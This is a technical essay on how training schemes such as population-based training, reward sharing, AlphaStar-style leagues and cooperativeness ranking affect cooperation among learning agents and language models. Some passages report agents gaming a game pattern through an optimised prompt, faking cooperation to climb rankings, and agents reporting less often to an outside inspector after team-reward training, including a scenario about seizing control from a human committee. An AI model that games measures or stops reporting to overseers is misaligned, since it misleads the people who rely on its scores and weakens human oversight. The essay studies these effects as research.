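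Jaderberg and colleagues tested teamwork by removing the opponents and having two copies of the same agent fetch flags together. Agents trained by self-play with the default points scored 9 flags per match. Population-based training with the same points raised this to 14, the same as the game's scripted bots. Letting the point values evolve raised it to 23, and the full system, which also had a more elaborate memory, reached 37.

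These gains are in skill and coordination. Teammates in capture the flag win or lose together, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Wang and colleagues used the same training framework on Cleanup and Harvest, where agents can, and copied policies according to each agent's own return. With random groups, total reward fell to about 0 in Cleanup and settled at around 400 in Harvest, the total when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. As expected from the table, grouping agents by cooperativeness made a difference only when evolution could also change the rewards that the gradient updates optimized.

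### Why copying winners does not create assortment

Copying agents fills a population with relatives. Relatedness creates assortment only if relatives meet each other more often than they meet other agents, which doesn't happen under random matching.

In a small pool the index is even slightly negative, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. For pairs drawn at random without replacement from a pool of 50 with k cooperators, it is

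(k − 1)/49 − k/49 = −1/49,

or about −0.02. It does not depend on k. If the algorithm copies a cooperator ten times, cooperators meet more cooperators, but so do defectors, and the difference stays the same. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn about 1.06 less per game than defectors. Drawing with replacement would only raise the index to zero.

To make selection favour cooperation, the designer has to change who plays whom in scored games. One way is to have each agent play a copy of itself in a fraction p of its scored games and a random member of the pool in the rest. The index is then p − (1 − p)/49. When p is above about 0.35, the index exceeds one-third and cooperators outscore defectors.

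Even then, the gradient keeps lowering x between rounds of copying. In the earlier example, half the agents cooperated with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, and each agent played only against others from its own half. If copies of the first half replace the second, average cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If gradient learning then lowers every agent's x by more than 0.1 before the next round, the population ends up less cooperative than it was before the copying.

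Copying has also removed the differences in cooperativeness that selection acts on. Since the original method mutates only the training settings, new differences have to come from learning. Selection might favour a low learning rate, because agents that learn slowly also lose their cooperativeness slowly. A more useful response is to change the reward so that the gradient stops pushing towards defection.

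### Sharing reward instead of sorting agents

Suppose each player's training reward includes a share α of its partner's reward. (This α is not the learning rate in the earlier policy-gradient formula.) The player's reward becomes

(by − cx) + α(bx − cy).

With y held constant, the slope in x is αb − c, so cooperation grows when α exceeds c/b, which is one-third here. The slope does not depend on the partner's behaviour, so the condition is the same under random matching, in self-play and against a defector.

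This is Hamilton's rule with α in place of relatedness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) makes the connection explicit by giving agents artificial genes. Each agent's reward includes the others' rewards, weighted by how similar their genes are. In its example, two agents share three-quarters of their genes, which would give a slope of 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 in the dilemma used here. The genes do not have to affect behaviour, so the designer could assign the weights directly.

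In other work, players transfer reward to each other, which leaves the total unchanged. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), each player keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest s at which everyone still prefers to cooperate is the game's self-interest level, and a lower level means a harder dilemma. In one of the paper's two-player examples, the level is three-quarters. This agrees with the result above, because a player who keeps three-quarters of its own reward and receives one-quarter of its partner's weights the partner's reward one-third as much as its own.

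In the five-player public goods game from earlier, contributing lowers a player's own reward by a net 0.4 and raises each of the other four players' rewards by 0.6. A player therefore benefits from contributing when each of the others' rewards counts for more than one-sixth as much as their own, which is equivalent to s being below 0.6. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps, such as Cleanup and Harvest. It also shows that sharing rewards can produce partial cooperation. If contributions beyond a certain point return less, there is a range of s in which players contribute only up to that point.

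Team reward (α = 1) gives every player the same total, which removes the disagreement between gradient and selection. When two copies always receive the same reward, changing both has exactly twice the effect of changing one, so the two slopes have the same sign. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves the general result that when identical players share a payoff and no small change to their common policy raises that payoff, no player can raise it by deviating alone.

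The algorithm must also use the shared reward to choose which agents to copy. An agent trained with α = 0.5 cooperates with defectors and gets a lower game score than they do. If the algorithm ranks agents by their individual game scores, it will replace that agent with a copy of a defector. Wang and colleagues avoided this conflict in one of their designs by evolving a common reward function based on the whole group's return.

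### Whose reward counts

Assortment and reciprocity reward an agent for cooperating because cooperators receive more cooperation than defectors do. Reward sharing rewards an agent for helping its partner even if the partner doesn't cooperate, so the agent has no reason to learn whether its partner cooperates. Piche and colleagues trained language models on the sum of both players' rewards in the coin game. These models earned 49.9 each when paired with each other, close to the maximum, while greedy agents paired with each other earned 27.5 each. When a cooperator played a greedy agent, the cooperator earned 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6.

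Piche and colleagues got better results from a third update, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could expect on average. The update multiplies the partner's advantage by a running total of the agent's recent advantages, then adds the result to the agent's own advantage. In effect, α takes the sign of that running total, so the update strengthens actions that help the partner after a good run and actions that hurt the partner after a bad one.

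Agents trained this way earned 41.6 each when playing each other and lost only narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues froze one of the agents trained this way and trained a new selfish learner against it, the learner came to cooperate. The method is less reliable than summing rewards, since two of eight runs produced greedy agents. The agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In a second bargaining game, without messages, Advantage Alignment produced greedy agents unless the pool of training opponents included stored earlier versions of the agents.

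Both methods need the partner's rewards during training, and a designer often won't have them for people or for other companies' agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) has each agent estimate them instead. The agent fits a model to its own experience of what brings reward, then applies the model to what happens to others. It has to store its own past rewards, because an agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples and would otherwise forget how much reward they bring. These estimates could let agents consider partners whose rewards nobody reports, but they are likely to be wrong about partners whose preferences differ from the agent's own.

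How a team's reward is divided can also affect models after training. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave language models a choice between taking a small sure reward for themselves and giving up some reward to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Uncovering the hazard always helped the team, but Malenfant varied how much of the team's reward went to the model that did it. If uncovering the hazard reduces its reward by 0.2, the model needs a 55% share of the team's reward to come out ahead, so an equal split between two agents is not enough.

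GPT-5.6 Sol followed the predicted threshold closely, never helping when its share was just below it and always helping when its share was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra followed it almost as closely. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the threshold but still helped in 46% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of such cases. How often Fable 5 helped depended on the set-up. In a version where the other agent was a model instead of a script, it uncovered the hazard in 56% of episodes when doing so was free and in 6% when doing so lowered its payoff by 0.15.

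A reward for team results does not necessarily teach agents to help each other. Malenfant had an optimiser rewrite the prompt of a model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying to uncover hazards. The new prompt exploited a pattern in the game: the hazard was always the option with the highest listed value. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

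In the largest recent test of team reward, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to work as a company. A chief executive and up to eight specialists share one set of weights, and everything any of them writes is credited with the organisation's total reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. This raised average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%, though it took large batches of experience to get a usable signal.

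Zarov and colleagues then tested successive versions of the model on social dilemmas it had not been trained on. In a public goods game, agents at first contributed about half of what they had, then 81%, then 31%, and finally about half. When agents could punish free riders, contributions stayed above 90% throughout. In a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is rewarded only if enough others cooperate too, the share of agents who cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff but did not talk more about self-interest, so the decline looks more like a loss of trust than an unwillingness to help.

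In another game, players on two teams could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them into a pool that benefited all eight players. Spending against the other team fell from 56% to around 10%, but the common pool never received more than 1%. Contributions to the pool were already that low at the first test, so later training failed to raise them but did not cause the problem.

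Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would report problems to people outside the organisation. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions. In a scenario where they could take control away from a human committee, they reported a concern to an independent inspector in every early run, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 of the 200 training steps onward. In a cyberattack scenario, reporting fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, it fell from 68% to under 40% and then largely recovered.

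If agents learn to care only about rewards that count in training, we would expect the two lasting declines, because reporting to outsiders earned the organisation nothing. Zarov and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, but their experiments don't isolate the cause, and the recovery in the third scenario doesn't fit it well. A stronger test would be to train a second model the same way but with an added reward for justified reports, and compare the two.

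## How league training chooses opponents, and what that does to cooperators

League training picks an agent's opponents according to its past results. In a social dilemma, those results depend partly on whether the agent cooperates, so a league can create assortment without anyone intending it. AlphaStar used two rules for picking opponents, which would affect cooperators very differently.

### AlphaStar's league

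Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once, all starting from networks that imitated human players. The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The system periodically saved a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a frozen player, which could serve as an opponent but no longer learned.

| Agents | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Restart from the imitation network |
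|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% past exploiters and players they can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past versions if the exploiter rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | A quarter of the time |

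The main agents were the ones meant for use. One kind of exploiter looked for weaknesses in the main agents and another looked for weaknesses in the whole league, and the main agents then had to fix what they found. In a smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

Games against past players follow a method that Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play. Let w be the learner's estimated chance of beating a particular opponent. The learner meets that opponent with a probability proportional to one of two weights:

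- hard opponents: (1 − w)^p
- even matches: w(1 − w)

With p = 2, the hard rule gives a weight of 0.64 to an opponent the learner beats 20% of the time, 0.25 to one it beats half the time and 0.01 to one it beats 90% of the time. The even-match rule gives the same opponents 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09. The hard rule was the default because it pushes an agent to beat everyone instead of doing well on average. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the even-match rule, since an agent learns little from opponents far above its level.

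### Policy-space response oracles

The league is closely related to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general method for growing a pool of policies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every combination of policies in the pool and record the average payoffs in a table.
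2. Treat the table as a game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy, and compute a probability for each policy.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as it can against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Step 2 sets the matching scheme, which is the probability of training against each opponent. Self-play and fictitious self-play correspond to particular choices of these probabilities. If the probabilities are a Nash equilibrium of the table, the method is the older double oracle algorithm. AlphaStar's league instead uses weights based on win rates.

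In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the Nash version converges to an equilibrium of the full game. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that this guarantee fails in other games. Those games can also have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that new policies will overfit to whichever one the method picks.

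In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) extended PSRO to games with any number of players and any payoffs. They prove that their version, JPSRO, converges to a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is the standard example of such a device.

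In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player told to cooperate would gain c by defecting, whatever the partner was told. Training that converges to a correlated equilibrium therefore converges to mutual defection.

The repeated game has cooperative equilibria, but PSRO may never find the policies that form them. It starts from a policy that acts at random, cooperating half the time no matter what the other player does, so the best response is to defect in every round. The best response to that defector is also to defect in every round, so training can't improve the policy further. Even if a new policy happened to reciprocate, it would gain no reward from doing so against any partner in the pool.

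NashConv, the usual measure of progress, would not reveal the problem. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. That sum is zero, the best possible value, at mutual defection.

Results in games that mix common and conflicting interests are inconsistent. In tests by Marris and colleagues, JPSRO found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in Sheriff, a game in which a smuggler and a sheriff negotiate over bribes. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, reran JPSRO alongside a new version that stores all the policies in one network. Neither version reached the highest total payoff in Sheriff or in a trading game where both players receive the same payoff.

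Liu and colleagues trace the difference to how the software broke ties. In the earlier tests it always chose the first of several equally good actions, which happened to help the players coordinate. That help disappeared once ties no longer favoured the first action. They conclude that such methods can be expected to reach an equilibrium, but that nobody can predict whether it will be good.

### The two rules in a one-shot dilemma

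A hypothetical calculation illustrates how AlphaStar's rules would affect cooperators. Suppose every player in a large pool either always cooperates or always defects. A learner wins a game if it outscores its partner, and a draw counts as half a win. Players of the same type always draw, and a defector beats a cooperator.

| Learner | Opponent | w | Hard rule, (1 − w)² | Even-match rule, w(1 − w) |
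|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defector | Defector | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the hard rule, in a pool that is half cooperators, a cooperating learner meets another cooperator with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and a defecting learner never meets one. The index of assortativity is therefore 0.2, so cooperators earn more than defectors only if b exceeds 5c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn −0.4 a game and defectors earn 0.

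If only 10% of the pool cooperates, the chance falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.9), or about 0.027, and b must exceed 37c. If cooperators make up a share x of the pool, the index is x/(4 − 3x). With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than two-thirds of the pool, so the hard rule might preserve cooperation that is already common but could not help it spread from a low level.

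The hard rule still leaves cooperators less far behind defectors than random matching does. In the half-and-half pool, random matching gives cooperators 0.5 and defectors 1.5, a gap of 1, compared with 0.4 under the hard rule. The hard rule lowers both payoffs, but it lowers the defectors' payoff more because they meet fewer cooperators to exploit.

This result depends on counting only the learner's score. If the league also counted games in which an agent is another agent's opponent, defectors would gain from the cooperators sent to play them. Suppose each agent in the half-and-half pool chooses one opponent. Cooperators then meet a cooperator in one-third of their games, and defectors meet a cooperator in two-sevenths of theirs. The index drops below 0.05, and b must exceed 21c.

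The even-match rule pairs agents only with their own type, so cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 0. This makes the index 1, which means cooperators earn more whenever b exceeds c, even when they are rare, as long as each has another cooperator to play.

AlphaStar's main agents also spent 35% of their games in self-play. If a cooperator plays its own copy in self-play, those games contribute 0.35 to the index, just above the one-third required when b = 3 and c = 1. When cooperators are rare, the self-play share therefore matters far more than the hard rule.

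### Policies that cooperate some of the time

Complete sorting requires agents that always cooperate or always defect. For probabilistic policies in the one-shot game, w is 0.5 plus half the amount by which the opponent's chance of cooperating exceeds the learner's. Suppose half the pool cooperates 60% of the time and half cooperates 40% of the time. Each agent has a win rate of 0.5 against its own kind, and 0.4 or 0.6 against the other kind. The even-match weights are then 0.25 and 0.24, so matching is almost random. The index is about 0.02 under either rule.

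Newly initialized agents tend to behave alike, so both rules would have little effect at the start of training. By the time agents differ enough for the even-match rule to sort them, gradient learning may have turned nearly all of them into defectors.

### Why a learner may not notice

Even complete sorting helps cooperation only if the algorithm responds to it. AlphaStar's agents learn by policy gradient, and the league does not replace weak agents with copies of strong ones. The gradient includes only reward from the same game, so it leaves out the effect a cooperative act has on the agent's opponents many games later.

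Suppose a cooperator in a fully sorted league starts to defect, and the league estimates win rates from the last 100 games against each type. The agent's estimated win rate against cooperators rises from 0.5 to 1 over the next 100 games. Until it reaches 1, the agent meets only cooperators, because its earlier win rate against defectors is zero, so the league gives them no weight. During these games it earns 3 a game instead of 2, so training reinforces the defection. Once the league matches it with defectors, cooperating would earn −1 a game instead of 0, so the agent has no incentive to return to cooperating.

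Vinyals and colleagues ran extra evaluation games to keep the win rates up to date. That would shorten the delay, but defection would still earn more within every game. To make the sorting matter, a designer could add a copying step based on scores from the sorted games, or train agents on their reward over many games instead of one.

### Exploiters in a social dilemma

In the one-shot dilemma, an exploiter learns to defect whatever the main agents do. If they cooperate, it beats them every time, passes the 70% test, leaves a frozen copy in the league and starts again. If the league has ten cooperators and ten defectors, adding ten exploiter copies cuts the cooperators' share from half to one-third, and under the hard rule b must then exceed 9c instead of 5c. The even-match rule would protect cooperators from these copies, but agents that don't meet defectors can't learn to stop cooperating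 with them.

Exploiters might therefore be useful in the repeated game, because an agent that cooperates unconditionally loses heavily to them and so has an incentive to become more like tit-for-tat. Whether this works depends largely on what the exploiters are rewarded for.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, studied adversaries rewarded for lowering a partner's score. This reward is harmless in zero-sum games, where lowering the opponent's score raises one's own, but in cooperative games the adversary learns to ruin the task for both players. The partner then learns nothing, because no response would have worked. They therefore allow only adversaries whose policy is a best response to at least one possible partner.

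Each adversary trains purely for its own reward, alongside a second agent called the manipulator. The manipulator acts so that the adversary, by adapting to it, becomes difficult for its intended partner to play with. In several cooperative games, this method avoided sabotage and produced more robust agents.

The remedy would exclude exploiters that give up reward just to hurt another agent, but it would not keep defectors out of a social dilemma, since always defecting is the best response to a partner that always cooperates.

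### Why winning is the wrong score

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner. Over 100 rounds, it loses 3 to −1 against a player who always defects and 201 to 197 against one who defects only in the last round. A league that records only wins and losses would count both results as the same loss, although in the second match both players earn almost as much as they can. An exploiter trained against tit-for-tat in such a league would also get the same reward for finding either strategy.

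*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a many-player example. Language models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. Huynh and colleagues prove that a player who contributes less than another in the same game has the higher expected payoff, unless the loss is certain, in which case the two payoffs are equal.

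Suppose the probability of loss is 90% if the pool misses its target, and five players contribute their fair share of 20. If the sixth player also contributes 20, all six keep 20. If the sixth contributes 18, the pool misses its target, and the sixth player's expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2, which is still higher than the expected payoff of 2 for each of the others.

Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate agents imitating higher earners. In a population of six at a single table, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, and the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, it favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. The simulation selected among finished models rather than training them in a league, but it supports ranking agents by their own payoffs across many groups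 instead of by whether they beat their partners.

Using points instead of wins does not fix the hard rule. If we replace w with the dilemma's payoffs, rescaled so that −1 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, defectors are still the hardest opponents for cooperators. In the half-and-half pool, the index falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

Regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned against the same partner, looks like a more promising basis for choosing partners. Lauffer and colleagues adapt an existing regret-based method for this purpose. In the 100-round game, a permanent defector earns 3 against tit-for-tat but could have earned 201, so its regret is 198. Against another defector, its regret is zero. An unconditional cooperator has a regret of 100 against a defector and only 1 against tit-for-tat. A league that favoured high-regret partners would therefore pair defectors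 with reciprocators, and unconditional cooperators with defectors, because those are the partners each has most to learn from. The drawback is the computation needed to estimate the best response to every partner.

Ratings for the whole league need the same care. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, notes that an agent's performance in these games can only be measured relative to a population. It reports deviation ratings, which extend the idea behind Elo to games that are not zero-sum.

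### Experiments are scarce

There appears to be no published test of AlphaStar's opponent rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Cleanup or Harvest. Most work on league-like training outside pure competition concerns teams. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and Yu, 2023) trains a main policy against its own past versions and a separate population of counter-policies, and its football agents beat earlier models in over 94% of games. Liu and colleagues tested their method on capture the flag and on a simulated cheetah, with different players controlling its front and rear legs. In all these tasks, teammates succeed or fail together. Players in the board game Diplomacy must decide whether to stay loyal to their allies, but they still compete for the same territory.

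Lanctot and colleagues came closer in an experiment where two agents collected apples. But the apples grew back at a fixed rate and the agents could not attack each other, so the experiment tested neither restraint nor aggression. Their more informative result, on coordination, came from a game of laser tag. Independently trained agents lost between 34% and 72% of their reward, depending on the map, when paired with agents from other runs. A parallel version of PSRO cut the loss to between 6% and 15%. A varied pool can evidently make agents less dependent on familiar partners, but the result is weak evidence about whether they would cooperate when defecting earns more reward.

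The two closest experiments on actual dilemmas were described earlier. Piche and colleagues' language models stayed greedy when trained against stored opponents. Weis and colleagues saw cooperation in a mixed pool, but they used fixed proportions of each kind of partner instead of choosing opponents by results.

A direct test would be to train the same learners in the repeated dilemma under random matching, the hard rule and the even-match rule, each with and without exploiters and with and without copying of high scorers. If the calculation above is a good guide, the even-match rule should help most when high scorers are copied and the agents already differ in how much they cooperate.

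## Matching agents by how cooperative they have been

AlphaStar's rules sort agents by how often they win, which depends only partly on whether they cooperate. A designer can instead measure how much agents cooperate and match them by that. Wang and colleagues did this in Cleanup and Harvest, in the most direct test of assortment in population-based training.

### Fifty agents, ranked and grouped

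The 50 agents played in groups of five and were matched either at random or by rank, based on how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup, an agent's rank depended on how many steps it had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it depended on how far the agent's return had fallen below the players' average, on the assumption that an agent with fewer apples had shown more restraint.

Some agents also had a reward network, a tiny neural network whose output the system added to the agent's game reward. Its inputs were the rewards that all five players had recently collected, and each reward's weight halved about every 27 steps. The network could therefore make an agent treat other players' apples as a reward or a penalty. It changed only through copying and mutation, not through gradient learning. The system chose which agents to copy by their game reward alone, averaged over roughly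 the last thousand games.

| Matching | Reward network | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | High | High |
| Random | Shared by all five players | High | High |

Under random matching, when a network makes its agent clean, the other four players benefit whether or not they clean too. The agent gives up apples and gets no better partners in return, so selection favours selfish networks. When agents are matched by cooperativeness, those whose networks reward them for other players' apples clean more, so they are matched with other cleaners, collect more apples and get copied.

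The third row is more surprising, because copying also passes on the policy, so a habit of cleaning could have spread without a reward network. It probably did not because learning from game reward gradually removes the habit between rounds of copying. Once all the agents clean equally little, ranking them cannot separate the more cooperative from the less cooperative. Assortment therefore needs an inherited trait that learning does not overwrite, which the reward network supplied. Wang and colleagues conclude only that both the networks and the matching were needed.

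Their error bars show variation between agents in one population, not between separate training runs. The gaps between the rows are large, but the results do not show how often a new run would end in cooperation.

### One reward network for the whole group

For the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues evolved the reward networks in a separate population from the policies. For each game, the system drew five policies at random and gave them all the same reward network. It scored each policy on its own return and the network on the total return of all five. Agents trained this way did as well as agents matched by cooperativeness and the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

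The policies were matched at random, but the reward networks had complete assortment because all five players in a game used the same one. When a network led one player to clean, the apples that the other four ate counted towards the network's score. There was still some selection for free riding, since the system copied policies with high individual returns, but each copied policy then kept learning from the shared reward.

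The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough to treat other agents' rewards as rewarding. In Harvest, the network's two final weights were large and opposite in sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a check on agents that take too many apples. A version that used expected rewards instead of received ones was less stable and usually scored lower, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their rewards.

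Later work has applied the same kind of group-level selection to language models, with written rules in place of a reward network. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), six agents in two teams gathered materials on a small grid, and every ten turns an overseer eliminated the agent that contributed least. All six followed the same list of rules. An automated search kept rewriting the list and favoured versions with a higher group score, which combined output, survival and lack of conflict.

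The best evolved list of rules scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. A list telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a description of the game scored 0.332. The agents told to be harmless, like those following the evolved rules, never attacked each other. They lost points because 62% of their actions were social, mostly messages, compared with 1% under the evolved rules. The search therefore improved coordination much more than willingness to cooperate.

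In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes a single program that every player runs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares feedback based on reward alone with feedback that also covers group measures such as equality and sustainability. During development, the program never interacts with players running different code.

Small groups may also help cooperation without any shared component. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instructed three language models to write either collective or selfish strategies for repeated dilemmas. They then simulated 512 users who tended to imitate peers with higher payoffs. In a public goods game, total payoffs settled at 65% of the possible range with groups of four and at 4% with groups of 64.

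Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, which then do well enough to attract imitators. This is doubtful because random grouping doesn't make fixed cooperators any more likely than defectors to meet cooperators, however small the groups are. If lucky groupings were the cause, more games per generation should also have averaged them out, but the number of games each agent played barely affected the results. A simpler explanation is that a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Many of the strategies also cooperated only if enough others had done so in the previous round, and one player has more influence on that number in a small group.

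### A procedure for the designer

A designer who wants to match agents by behaviour would follow four steps:

1. Choose the measure. It should count acts that cost the agent something and benefit the others. In Cleanup, this could be the number of steps in which the agent's cleaning actually removed waste.
2. Rank. Average the measure over several games, order the whole pool by it, and break ties at random.
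3. Group. Put the top five agents together, then the next five, and so on. Keep some games for random groups.
4. Refresh. Update the ranking more often than the algorithm copies agents.

Wang and colleagues' Harvest measure treats earning less than average as a sign of cooperation, but an agent can also earn less because it is bad at finding apples or because another player has just fined it 50 points. If the average covers only the players in the same game, sorting agents by cooperativeness also makes the measure less informative, because five equally restrained agents all score zero, and so do five equally greedy ones. Counting how often an agent leaves the last apples in a patch would avoid both problems.

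Differences in ability can also undermine a ranking. *Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* (2017) analyses a public goods game that groups players by how much they contribute. If every player has a different budget and can contribute any part of it, nobody contributes in the only equilibrium, because the richest member of a group can always give slightly less without losing its place. If players must contribute all or nothing, cooperative equilibria are possible, but the poorest group never contributes because its members cannot reach a better group. A ranking by total waste removed would put agents that are bad at cleaning in a similar position.

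The five-player game from earlier, with b = 3 and c = 1, shows how quickly the ranking has to respond. A cooperator in a fully sorted pool earns 2 a game. If it starts to defect, it earns 2.4 until the ranking moves it down among the defectors, where it earns 0. Defecting raises its total only if the move takes more than five-sixths of the period over which the algorithm scores it. Wang and colleagues were well within this limit, because their Cleanup ranking used only the last game while their copying score covered about a thousand.

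### How much ranking error cooperation survives

In this game, cooperators do better when assortment exceeds 0.67. Suppose the ranking puts each agent on the wrong side with probability e, and the system then groups agents at random within each side. In a large pool that is half cooperators, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability (1 − e)² + e², and a defector's partner with probability 2e(1 − e). The difference is (1 − 2e)², so with four partners the condition is

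4(1 − 2e)² > 0.67.

This holds as long as e is below about 30%. The scheme tolerates less error when cooperators are rare, because misplaced defectors then make up more of the supposedly cooperative side:

| Share of cooperators in the pool | Highest error rate at which they still do better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 14% |

Averaging scores over more games reduces the error. Suppose the gap between the average scores of cooperators and defectors is two-thirds of the standard deviation of an agent's score from game to game. In a pool that is half cooperators, a ranking based on one game puts about 37% of agents in the wrong half. Averaging over four games reduces this to 25%.

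Even a perfect ranking cannot help a lone cooperator, but in a pool of 50 it can help two. Grouped with three defectors, the two cooperators earn 0.2 each, while the 48 defectors average 0.075. But the three defectors in their group earn 1.2 each, the highest score in the pool, so an algorithm that copied the top scorer after a single round would copy a defector. Scoring agents over many games solves this if different defectors are grouped with the cooperators each time.

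In *Adding noise to the institution*, Nax, Balietti and colleagues (2017) tested such a ranking on people. In each round, 16 participants received 20 coins each and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters added random noise to the contributions, ranked the participants by the results and split them in rank order into four groups of four. Each coin contributed then paid half a coin to every member of the contributor's group.

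Without noise, this game has an equilibrium in which 14 players contribute everything and two contribute nothing. The two free riders share the bottom group with two unlucky contributors and earn 40 each, while contributors average about 37. A contributor who switched to free riding would earn only 30, because the bottom group would then contain one contributor instead of two. Ranking can therefore support high contributions even when some players free ride.

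Participants came close to this equilibrium. On average, they earned about 9 coins more per round than under random grouping when the ranking was exact, and about 7 more when the noise had a variance of 20. That is little noise, since a free rider would outrank a full contributor in fewer than one comparison in a thousand. The online sessions with variances of 100 and 1,000 are more informative, because such reversals would occur about 8% and 33% of the time. In theory, nobody should have contributed in these sessions, but contributions stayed at an intermediate level. People may have contributed out of a sense of fairness, which agents trained only on their own reward would not have.

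### Agents that game the measure

The error rates above assume that mistakes are random. An agent that consistently looks cooperative without helping is a more serious problem, because copying can spread its behaviour. In a large pool, such an agent has the same partners on average as real cooperators but earns a net 0.4 more per game by not contributing. It will gradually replace them, even if the system ranks every other agent accurately. Green-beard cooperation has the same weakness when agents can carry the marker without helping.

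In this example, faking cooperation stops being worthwhile once it lowers the agent's reward by at least 0.4 per game. If the Cleanup measure counted every use of the cleaning action, an agent could clean where there was no waste while it waited for apples to grow, and lose almost no reward. If the measure counts only the steps that remove waste, the agent has to remove waste to be rated as cooperative.

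Policy-gradient training gives an agent little incentive to learn to fake cooperation, because the better partners arrive in later games. Selection can still favour agents that happen to fake it, and language models could do so deliberately. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that high contributions in a population of language models may reflect imitation, shared expectations or an attempt to earn favourable treatment. One way to detect such an attempt is to compare an agent's behaviour in games that affect its ranking with its behaviour in games it has been told do not affect it.

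Ranking can also encourage sabotage. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation, the lowest contributor is eliminated, so reducing a rival's contribution helps an agent survive as much as raising its own. A matchmaker that ranks agents creates a milder form of this incentive, because an agent can move up by stopping others from cleaning. Grouping agents by fixed thresholds, such as 200 useful cleaning steps a game, would remove most of it.

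A signal that the designer assigns is harder for agents to game, but it doesn't show how cooperative an agent has been. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, the 64 agents could tell their opponents apart and learned to help those whose assigned genes were similar enough to their own, whether or not these opponents helped in return.

### Cooperators that never meet a defector

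Cooperators get less practice with defectors as sorting improves. An agent that always contributes does well in a sorted group but loses 0.4 a game among four defectors. Training in a fully sorted pool would not teach it to stop contributing when grouped with defectors.

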